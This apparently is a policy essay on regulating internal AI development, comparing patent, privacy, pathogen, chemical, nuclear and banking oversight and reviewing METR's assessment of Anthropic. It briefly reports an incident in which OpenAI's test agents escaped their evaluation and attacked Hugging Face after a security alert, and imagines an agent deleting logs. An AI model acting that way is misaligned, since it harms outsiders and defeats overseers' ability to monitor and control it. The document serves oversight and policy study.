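*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asking for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, OpenAI's leaders want laboratories to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

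David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want to secure their position and keep out competitors. Guha and colleagues had raised this concern about licensing soon after Biden's order, warning that some AI regulation could strengthen powerful incumbents.

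A company that knows how the government will test its model can prepare better than one that does not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the White House's unpublished testing framework, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations from across the political spectrum asked for the framework to be published.

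The objection applies to some parts of Amodei's plan more than others. Mandatory testing and embedded evaluators cost money, and a company with thousands of staff can afford them more easily than a new competitor can. The waiting period would mainly burden whoever had just trained the strongest model, so it would be a poor way for a leader to protect itself. A limit on the whole industry's pace is more suspicious, because it could keep the leading companies ahead. That would depend on whether a company that was behind could keep catching up.

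In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Amodei partly accepts this in his November essay, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since one company that defects could put the public at risk. But the people who know most about the next training run still work for the companies, so lawmakers would depend on them for much of the technical detail.

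Another objection is that American limits would help China catch up. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason, and wants to combine domestic rules with stronger controls on chips, remote access to data centres and the copying of American models. These measures might preserve an American lead for some time, but they would not reveal what Chinese developers were doing with unreleased models.

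*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", but the other laboratories' statements suggest that the industry has received them more warmly than Washington has. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse when the current Congress ends that month, unless it passes first.

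## Laws in other fields that apply to use, processing or possession

AI law has only recently begun to regulate training and internal use, but laws in other fields have long applied to work that never leaves a company's premises. Kwon and Casper mention drug regulation, where a company must submit detailed trial protocols to the government before it begins testing. Patent law, data protection law, and the American rules on dangerous pathogens and new chemicals also apply even when nothing is sold or published. The research exemptions in these laws vary widely, which matters for AI because a developer can describe most of its internal work as research.

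### Private use of a patented invention

Under the U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent*, anyone who "makes, uses, offers to sell, or sells" a patented invention in the United States without permission infringes the patent. A company that builds a patented machine infringes even if nobody else sees the machine or buys what it produces, and even if the company has never heard of the patent.

Copyright and patent law treat what people do in private in nearly opposite ways. An engineer may use a method described in a copyrighted manual but can't freely copy the manual. Anyone may read a published patent, but only the owner and those with permission may carry out the method it claims. Patent law has no general fair use defence, because a patent gives its owner control over the use of the invention itself, and a company benefits from a better process even if the public can't see it. Sag's tolerance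 of unseen copying therefore depends on what copyright protects, and we can't assume it extends to other fields of law.

Courts excuse very few private experiments with patented inventions. The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). John Madey, a physicist, owned two patents covering equipment in the laser laboratory he had moved from Stanford to Duke. Duke removed him as the laboratory's director in 1997, and he resigned the next year. Duke kept using the equipment, so he sued. The trial judge ruled for Duke, reasoning that it was using the lasers for research and not for profit.

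The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reversed that ruling. It limited the exemption to acts done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". Research that furthers an institution's "legitimate business" does not qualify, even if it has no commercial application. Duke's business included educating students and attracting grants, and its research helped with both. The court also held that Duke had to prove the exemption applied. It sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether Duke was liable.

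Cai wrote in *Madey v. Duke University*, an article about the case, that the court had practically eliminated the defence in academic research. Saunders (2003) argued that the court was wrong to treat university research as a business competing for prestige, students and grants. This objection is reasonable for universities, but it would do little to help an AI company, whose business is building better models. Under Madey's test, neither a company's work on a new training method nor most of its safety research would be exempt.

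Madey lost his claim over another device because he couldn't show that Duke had used it, although patent law would have covered any unauthorised use. The device was in Duke's laboratory but belonged to a different university. A professor at that university held the key that operated it and knew of no Duke staff who had used it. Madey pointed to papers the professor had written with Duke researchers, but the court considered it speculative to infer from them that Duke had used the device.

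One specific exemption in the US patent statute lets a company make and use a patented drug "solely for uses reasonably related" to producing information for drug regulators. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that this exemption can protect early experiments even if the company never submits the results. An AI law could similarly exempt tests that produce safety evidence for a regulator, without exempting everything a developer calls research.

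The U.S. Code also protects a company that was using an invention commercially, in good faith, at least a year before someone else applied for the patent or publicly disclosed the invention. "Internal commercial use" qualifies for this protection. The company must prove its earlier use by clear and convincing evidence, which gives it a reason to keep good records of its secret work.

Another provision deals with work done abroad, the problem that defeated Getty's claim in the United Kingdom over training. A company can infringe an American process patent by importing, selling or using a product made abroad with the patented process. This liability ends if later processes materially change the product, or if the product becomes a trivial part of something else. A legislature could use a similar rule to decide when a model built with another model's help should carry the same duties as the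 other model. The existing provision probably doesn't cover a model's weights, because the Federal Circuit held in 2003 that it applies to physical goods, not information.

Patents themselves would do little for AI safety, because an inventor can patent a dangerous method if it is new and useful, and can then license it to anyone. But patent law's verbs "makes" and "uses" would be valuable in an AI statute, because they would leave little room to dispute whether the statute covers internal use, as people do with "placing on the market".

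### Training as "processing"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, governs the processing of personal data. It defines processing as "any operation or set of operations which is performed on personal data", including collection, storage and use. Downloading web pages that contain people's names counts as processing, and so does training a model on those pages, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model. The company needs one of six legal bases to do either. AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interests against the rights of the people in the data.

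The GDPR relaxes some of these duties for scientific research. If there are safeguards for the people concerned, a researcher may reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it for longer, but the researcher still needs a legal basis.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied these rules to OpenAI after a bug in March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The authority learned of the bug, which affected 440 people in Italy, from press reports, and also investigated how OpenAI had trained its models. At the end of March it temporarily barred the company from processing the data of people in Italy. It lifted the ban in April on conditions that included requiring OpenAI to tell people about the training and let them object to it.

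In its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not documented a legal basis for training on personal data by the time it launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The company began its legal assessment in January 2023 and finished a first draft on February 24. The authority did not decide whether legitimate interests would have justified the training if OpenAI had documented that basis in time.

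OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" and told the Garante that its purpose was AI research, but the Garante treated it as a service offered to the public. It also criticised the phrase "to conduct research" in OpenAI's privacy policy because people could not tell from it precisely what the company was doing.

The decision also exposed a gap in the law's scope. A company with no base in the EU comes under the GDPR only if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-3 in the United States before ChatGPT's launch, when the GDPR did not apply to it, so the authority applied the law only from the day of ChatGPT's release. "Processing" is a very broad trigger, but for a foreign company the GDPR still began to apply when the product reached Europeans. An American developer with no European office could train a model on Italians'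 web pages, give it only to its American staff, and have a good argument that the GDPR did not cover it. A company based in the EU couldn't make this argument, because the law covers its processing wherever it takes place.

On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Italian authority no longer had the power to make it. When a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that country's authority normally leads on cross-border cases. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on February 15, 2024, a few weeks after the Italian authority formally began its case. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that the authority should have transferred the whole case to Ireland because it had not yet made a final decision.

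The Tribunale di Roma relied heavily on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The opinion says that the question of transferring a case arises "mainly" with continuing violations, and the court inferred that the same rule could also cover completed ones. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive. The court did not consider OpenAI's other grounds of appeal, so it did not rule on whether the company had trained its models lawfully.

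According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only final GDPR decision on the launch of generative AI in Europe. Regulators have achieved more by intervening while companies were training or preparing to train. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause plans to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices and better ways for people to object. In August 2024, the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently.

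These cases show that a regulator can stop a particular kind of training without waiting for a harmful output. But the regulator's power depends on whose data the company uses, and little on what the model will be able to do. If a company removed all personal data from its training set, it would have no GDPR duties for the training, even if the resulting model could break into other companies' servers.

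### Orders to delete a model

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead relied on its power over unfair and deceptive business practices and on a narrower law on children's data. In several settlements, it has required companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021, the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used millions of faces from users' photos to help develop face-recognition technology, which it then sold to businesses without giving them the photos. The settlement did not include a fine, but it required Everalbum to delete the photos it should not have kept and any models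 or algorithms developed even partly with users' photos.

The FTC's case against Everalbum concerned how the company had obtained and kept the data for its face-recognition product. The product revealed nobody's pictures, so regulators would have had little to object to under a rule that covered only outputs. But the case also depended on what Everalbum had told its users, and the FTC might have found it harder to pursue a company that had made no promises.

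In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applied because the app collected children's data. The act requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data they had collected unlawfully, and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

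Deleting a model can do more than the settlement in *Bartz*, which required Anthropic to destroy its pirated books but let it keep its models. Deletion takes away what the company gained from its unlawful work. Unlike a ban on selling the model, it also works when only staff use the model.

The remedy is harder to apply to a large language model. If 0.1% of the training data was unlawful, deleting the model would also destroy the value the company drew from the other 99.9%, and a court might consider that disproportionate. The company may also have used the model to write code or training data for its successor. The orders cover models built "in whole or in part" with the unlawful data, but it is unclear whether that includes a successor trained only on the first model's answers. Everalbum and WW both settled, so neither case led to a court ruling on these questions.

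European regulators may have a similar power. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board wrote that an authority could, depending on the facts, order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model. A safety law could also use the same remedy, requiring a developer to delete a model trained in breach of security rules, although a regulator would still need a way to check that no copies remained.

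### Registering to hold a pathogen

A laboratory in the United States must register with the federal government before it may "possess, use, or transfer" any pathogen or toxin on the Select Agent list, which includes the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Earlier rules, which resulted from a 1996 statute, covered only laboratories that sent or received these agents, so a laboratory that kept anthrax but never shipped it did not have to register. When someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, the government had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. Congress extended the rules to possession and use the following year.

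That change closely resembles a move from regulating released AI models to regulating internal ones. There is no general exemption for research, because research laboratories are the main places that hold these organisms. A registered laboratory must have a security plan, keep an inventory and appoint an official responsible for compliance. The government must approve everyone with access to the agents, after an FBI check. Some experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug used to treat it, also need separate permission.

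The rules include a narrower exemption for diagnostic laboratories. A hospital laboratory can't know in advance that a patient's sample contains a listed agent. It may handle the sample without registering if it reports the agent, keeps it secure, and transfers or destroys it, usually within seven days.

One of the best-known enforcement cases involved Texas A&M University. In February 2006 one of its researchers caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning equipment in a laboratory. The rules required the university to report this immediately, but it took more than a year to do so. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended all the university's work with listed agents in 2007, and the university agreed to pay $1 million in 2008. Much of the evidence came out because the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, requested documents under the state's public records law.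 An outsider couldn't use such a law to get a private AI company's records.

A comparable AI law would require a developer to register before it held the weights of certain models. Registration would cover theft and misuse by staff as well as release, and the government would at least know which companies to question. Listing models would be harder than listing pathogens. Officials can name the Ebola virus because scientists already know what it does, but for new models they would have to use computing power as a rough proxy for danger, or require registration once tests reveal a dangerous capability. For unexpected results, the law could follow the diagnostic exemption and give the developer a short period to report the model and then secure or delete it.

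Registration would also make research more expensive. Dias and colleagues (2010) found that the number of published papers and authors in anthrax and Ebola research grew after the rules tightened, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much research funding as before. This suggests that researchers can work under such a system, but that a legislature should be careful about how many models it puts on the list.

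The existing pathogen rules may also reduce the need for some AI regulation. Guha and colleagues compare fears about chatbots and bioweapons with the fears about synthetic biology in 2010, which did not come true. They suggest that regulating the laboratories and suppliers someone would need to make a weapon may be more effective than regulating language models. Models have become much more capable since they wrote, but anyone who wants to grow anthrax still needs the bacterium and somewhere to grow it. The argument doesn't apply to cyberattacks, for which a model may need only a computer and an internet connection.

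### Small quantities for research

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical for commercial purposes. Since 2016 the company has also had to wait for the agency's decision on the chemical's risks. Manufacturing triggers the duty, so it can apply to a chemical that a company makes only for use in its own factory.

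The Act exempts chemicals that a company makes in small quantities solely for research and development, if the company meets certain conditions. It may make no more than it reasonably needs for the research. A "technically qualified individual" must use the chemical or directly supervise the people who do. That person must be able to understand the risks and is responsible for the safety assessments. The company must also review what it knows about health risks and warn its researchers and anyone else it supplies with the chemical. It has to keep records, but it doesn't have to ask the EPA's permission or tell the agency that it is relying on the exemption.

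The Act, unlike the EU's REACH regulation, sets no fixed weight for "small" quantities. This lets the exemption cover very different kinds of research, but it also lets a company argue that it reasonably needed a large amount.

In 2012 Dover Chemical agreed to pay $1.4 million after the EPA alleged that it had manufactured chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, without giving the required notice. The company also agreed to stop making some of them. Dover made the chemicals to sell, so the case illustrates the duty to give notice before manufacture but does not test the research exemption.

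### Conditional and blanket exemptions

A blanket exemption depends only on the type of work a company is doing. The AI Act's exemption for testing and development before release is close to this, although it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A conditional exemption, like the one for chemicals, applies only if the company also does the work with some care.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's test was plainly research, so a blanket research exemption would have covered it however poorly the company had contained its agents. A narrower law might have exempted research on unreleased models only if a qualified person supervised it, the agents stayed in a contained environment, and the company monitored them. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not cover the test, so this exemption might never have applied. The company could then have faced a penalty before the agents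 reached Hugging Face, and the staff who let the test continue after a security alert in June would have had a legal reason to stop it.

The chemical rules would need changes to work for AI. Their warnings go mainly to people who handle the substance, whereas OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders who had no part in the research. An AI exemption would need a condition that protects people outside the company, such as containment tested before the experiment begins. And because a company decides whether it qualifies for the chemical exemption, the government may not learn that the company was wrong until after an incident.

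Conditions would probably burden small laboratories less than registration would. A university group training a modest model could easily name a qualified supervisor and keep records, without having to wait for permission. Registration makes more sense for a model whose weights would be dangerous if stolen, because that danger exists even when nobody is running an experiment.

| Law | Trigger | Treatment of research | Main sanctions |
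|---|---|---|---|
| US patent law | Making, using, selling, offering to sell or importing an invention | Almost no general exemption; specific exemption for producing drug-approval information | Damages; court order to stop |
| GDPR | Processing personal data | Some duties relaxed, with safeguards; a legal basis still required | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; orders to stop processing or erase data |
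| FTC Act and children's privacy law | Unfair or deceptive practices; collecting children's data without parental consent | No general exemption | Deletion of data and models; fines in some cases |
| US Select Agent rules | Possessing, using or transferring a listed agent | No general exemption; diagnostic laboratories exempt if they report, secure and then transfer or destroy the agent | Suspension of work; fines; up to five years in prison for knowing unregistered possession |
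| Toxic Substances Control Act | Manufacturing a new chemical for commercial purposes | Small quantities exempt if a qualified person supervises and the company warns of risks | Daily fines; criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations |

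## How a regulator can learn what happened inside

A law can cover every use of a dangerous model and still achieve little if nobody outside the company knows that the model exists. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its powers before it demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. Whether an internal model falls within those powers depends on facts such as how much computation the training took, what the model can do and how staff use it. Only the company has those facts, and the regulator can't compel the company to disclose them without first establishing its powers.

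New York's register of developers partly solves this circular problem, because companies have to come forward without being asked. Legislatures can also make a company prove what it did, put officials on its premises, or protect employees who speak up. Since 2026, some companies have voluntarily let outside evaluators see internal data.

### Making the company prove what it did

Patent law has dealt for decades with acts hidden inside factories. A competitor can secretly use a patented process for making a known chemical, and the chemical may look the same either way. Article 34 of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, therefore requires member countries to let courts order a defendant to prove that its process is different. Countries must also have courts presume that the defendant used the patented process in at least one of two situations: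 when the product is new, or when it is substantially likely that the defendant used the process and the patent owner has been unable to find out despite reasonable efforts.

In 1988 the United States adopted a rule based on likelihood and effort, now section 295 of its patent statute. Suppose a company has patented a way of making a sweetener with an unusual solvent. A rival with a factory abroad starts selling the same sweetener in the United States. The patent owner's chemists find traces of the solvent in the rival's product, and no other published process uses it. The owner asks the rival how it makes the sweetener, gets no answer, and can't persuade a foreign court to order a factory inspection.

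An American judge could now presume that the rival used the patented process. The rival can rebut this by producing its factory records, and the judge can allow only the patent owner's outside lawyers and experts to see them. Article 34 requires courts to consider defendants' interest in protecting their business secrets. A rival that used its own secret process wins if it has good records, but if it kept none, it may lose even though it did nothing wrong. The owner still needed some evidence to begin with, and got it by testing a product on sale. Its chemists would have had nothing to test if the rival had made the sweetener only for use in its own kitchens.

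French senators want to apply the same idea to AI training. Senator Laure Darcos introduced a bill in December 2025 that would change the rules of evidence without creating any new right, according to the French intellectual-property firm Dreyfus (2026). *Presumption of use, or how to deal with ‘unfair use’?* (2026) includes a translation of the bill. Its publisher, CEPIC, represents rights holders and supports the approach. Under the bill, a court would presume that an AI system had used a protected work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The British Copyright Council writes that the developer would then have to show that it had not used the work, or had used it lawfully, and would need traceable records of its training data to do so.

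Plausibility is a lower bar than the substantial likelihood that American patent law requires. The wording also helps with internal conduct because the indication doesn't have to come from output. Suppose a newspaper's server logs show that a developer's crawler copied its whole archive. The newspaper can't tell whether the developer trained on those pages, but under the French bill the logs might be enough to make the developer answer that question, even if it had never released the model. The newspaper would still have to know whose crawler it was, and operators can disguise their crawlers.

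Searching a stored dataset for a particular article is not very difficult, though developers can fairly object that it is hard to prove a negative about trillions of words. A company that deletes its data could keep a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. This would matter for a company like Anthropic, which agreed to destroy its pirated books. Fingerprints would show whether an exact file had been in the collection but could miss another edition of the same book.

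The bill has had broad support but was still not law in late July 2026. Szczepanski (2026), in *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works*, reports that the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, gave it a generally favourable opinion on March 19, 2026. The Senate passed it unanimously on April 8. It has since struggled to get a vote in the National Assembly. In May, the leaders of the Assembly's political groups left it off the agenda of a June week reserved for cross-party bills, according to ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly*. Electron Libre's *Darcos Bill* reports that the Assembly's cultural affairs committee approved the text unchanged, but that more than a hundred amendments, mainly from deputies in the centrist Renaissance party, kept it out of a planned public session.

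In March 2026 the European Parliament called for a similar presumption across the EU, which would apply when a developer had not disclosed its training material as required. The resolution isn't binding, and only the Commission can propose the necessary law. For now, as ActuIA notes, Article 53 of the AI Act requires some transparency about training data but leaves the burden of proof with the copyright owner.

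The American TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let a copyright owner ask a court clerk for a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit. The owner would need to believe in good faith that a developer had trained on their work. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the training material, or records good enough to identify it. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work. A developer that answered truthfully would not face this presumption. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress if it doesn't pass by early January 2027.

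These proposals concern copyright, but a safety law could also use a presumption to solve the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe. Training a very large model requires many chips in one or a few places, and a government can learn about them from chip sales and grid connections. A law could presume that anyone who has spent a year operating a cluster of the size covered by Biden's 2023 order has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The operator could rebut this with records of the jobs it ran, or, if it is a cloud provider, by identifying the customers who rented the machines.

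Such a presumption would work better for deciding whom a regulator may question than for deciding who has broken the law. Courts would probably resist convicting anyone because a company had failed to rebut the presumption, but a request for job records is fairly mild. A company could still avoid the presumption by splitting a run among smaller clusters, or by falsifying records that only it can check.

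### Inspectors on the premises

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site, rather than waiting for suspicious signs. Plant owners must give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, and their staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Kwon and Casper also note that inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data, so oversight doesn't depend on what the company chooses to report.

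Nobody may operate a nuclear reactor without a licence, so the NRC knows where every reactor is before it stations an inspector there. A similar programme for AI would first need a licence requirement or a register of developers. Otherwise, inspectors would go only to well-known companies.

Inspectors with constant access to a site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than half an inch of steel lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had continued for years while federal inspectors worked at the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own review found that the agency had failed to bring together information it already had, and the plant's owner later admitted that employees had given the agency false information.

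Large American banks also have teams of government examiners who read internal documents, question managers and issue written findings that the banks must address. Silicon Valley Bank had such examiners when it collapsed in March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by its vice chair, Michael Barr. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

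One of the bank's main problems was that it held long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Examiners noted weaknesses in how it managed this risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. Meanwhile, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. Examiners also planned to lower the bank's rating, but before they had finished, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day and the bank failed.

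According to the review, supervisors did not fully understand how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and were too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The examiners had ample information and legal authority, but their agency had made both hard to use.

An inspector at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 might have seen the security alert on June 27, when staff on call let the evaluation continue. A sceptical inspector with the power to stop a test for 24 hours might have been able to prevent the attack on Hugging Face alone. If the inspector could only write a finding for headquarters, it might not have been approved until August, too late to prevent the attack.

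An AI inspector would need to understand experiments that change every week, and AI companies would compete to hire the people who can do this. Inspectors who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share the staff's view of which risks are normal. Partly for this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant.

Bank supervision partly answers concerns about trade secrets. Examiners see a bank's most sensitive records, but the law makes their findings confidential and punishes officials who leak them. That confidentiality also meant that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors learned about the 31 open findings only after the bank had failed. If AI inspections were equally confidential, a legislature would have to rely on the regulator to act on any problems it found, since nobody outside would know about them.

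### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act gives the Commission two ways to examine a general-purpose model, though it does not put inspectors inside companies. One is Article 91, which lets the Commission require the provider to hand over the documents the Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The AI Office can discuss the matter with the provider before the Commission sends a request.

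Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance. The Office can also test a model to investigate systemic risks across the Union, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access or gives misleading answers. Officials must keep the provider's trade secrets confidential.

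These powers are stronger than anything California has for internal models, because the Commission can ask for the evidence behind a company's summary. One practical limit is that both articles apply only to providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission can use them on an unreleased research model only if the Act covers that model, which is disputed.

Testing a model shows how it behaves now, which may reveal little about what it did months ago. OpenAI has deactivated Internal Model 1, and even a perfect copy would not show which alerts OpenAI's staff saw in June. The Commission would need logs and messages to learn that. It can request them under Article 91, but it must trust the company to find and produce them. In competition cases, Commission officials can arrive at a company's offices unannounced, copy records and seal rooms, but Articles 91 and 92 do not give them that power.

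The AI Office's staff must also be able to interpret what they receive. The office can bring in outside help, and already gets technical assistance from METR. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which have given it access to models. Few people have the skills for this work, so a regulator may have to share its experts with the companies it oversees.

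### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowing is the most direct way for a regulator to learn what happened inside a developer, because an employee can tell the regulator that a model exists and why it is worrying. Kwon and Casper write that insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the violation or danger exists, but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and send monthly updates on the investigation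 to the person who made the report.

The law shifts the burden of proof here too. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A presumption is sensible here because the company controls most of the evidence about its reasons.

The protection may not cover an engineer who maintains training software and notices that an agent has been deleting logs, because that engineer may have no formal responsibility for safety incidents. It also excludes contractors, because they are not employees. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more broadly if they report a suspected violation of law, but much of what might worry an engineer about internal testing is legal. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and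 Casper.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

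The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The three feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

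Both accounts could be partly true. A company that invites an evaluator can still limit what employees send to the evaluator, and an employee can break such a rule while trying to make the evaluation more accurate. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. Even unresolved, the dispute could make other employees more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

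SB 53 might not have protected the researchers even if their account is entirely correct. Their jobs probably qualified, but METR is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority, and routine cooperation with an evaluator may not involve a specific danger or a violation. A legislature that wanted to rely on outside evaluators could protect employees who truthfully answer an approved evaluator's questions.

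### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at internal AI research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

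Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when models became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Someone watching only public releases would miss those dates. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

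Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The estimates varied a good deal with the method:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
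|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including evidence the public can't see | About 2 times; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

The figure for all developers could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence, which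 is reasonable because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the result.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed apart from one jump. That is much harder to argue once the recent internal models are included. A regulator that judged Anthropic only by its releases could therefore have missed the trend that concerns many people most.

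### What Anthropic told the public

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report for August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

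In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But it judged that the public report had understated how much the models accelerated R&D, and it thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly twofold would have been more informative than describing it as less than twofold.

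Anthropic's public statement may well have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would have drawn a different conclusion if they had known how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. This is a good reason to doubt that a regulator can rely on summaries like those California receives about internal use, because an honest summary can omit the uncertainty a regulator most needs to know about.

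In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the evidence adequately supported the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error nobody could have found in a summary. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

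### Who decides what the public sees

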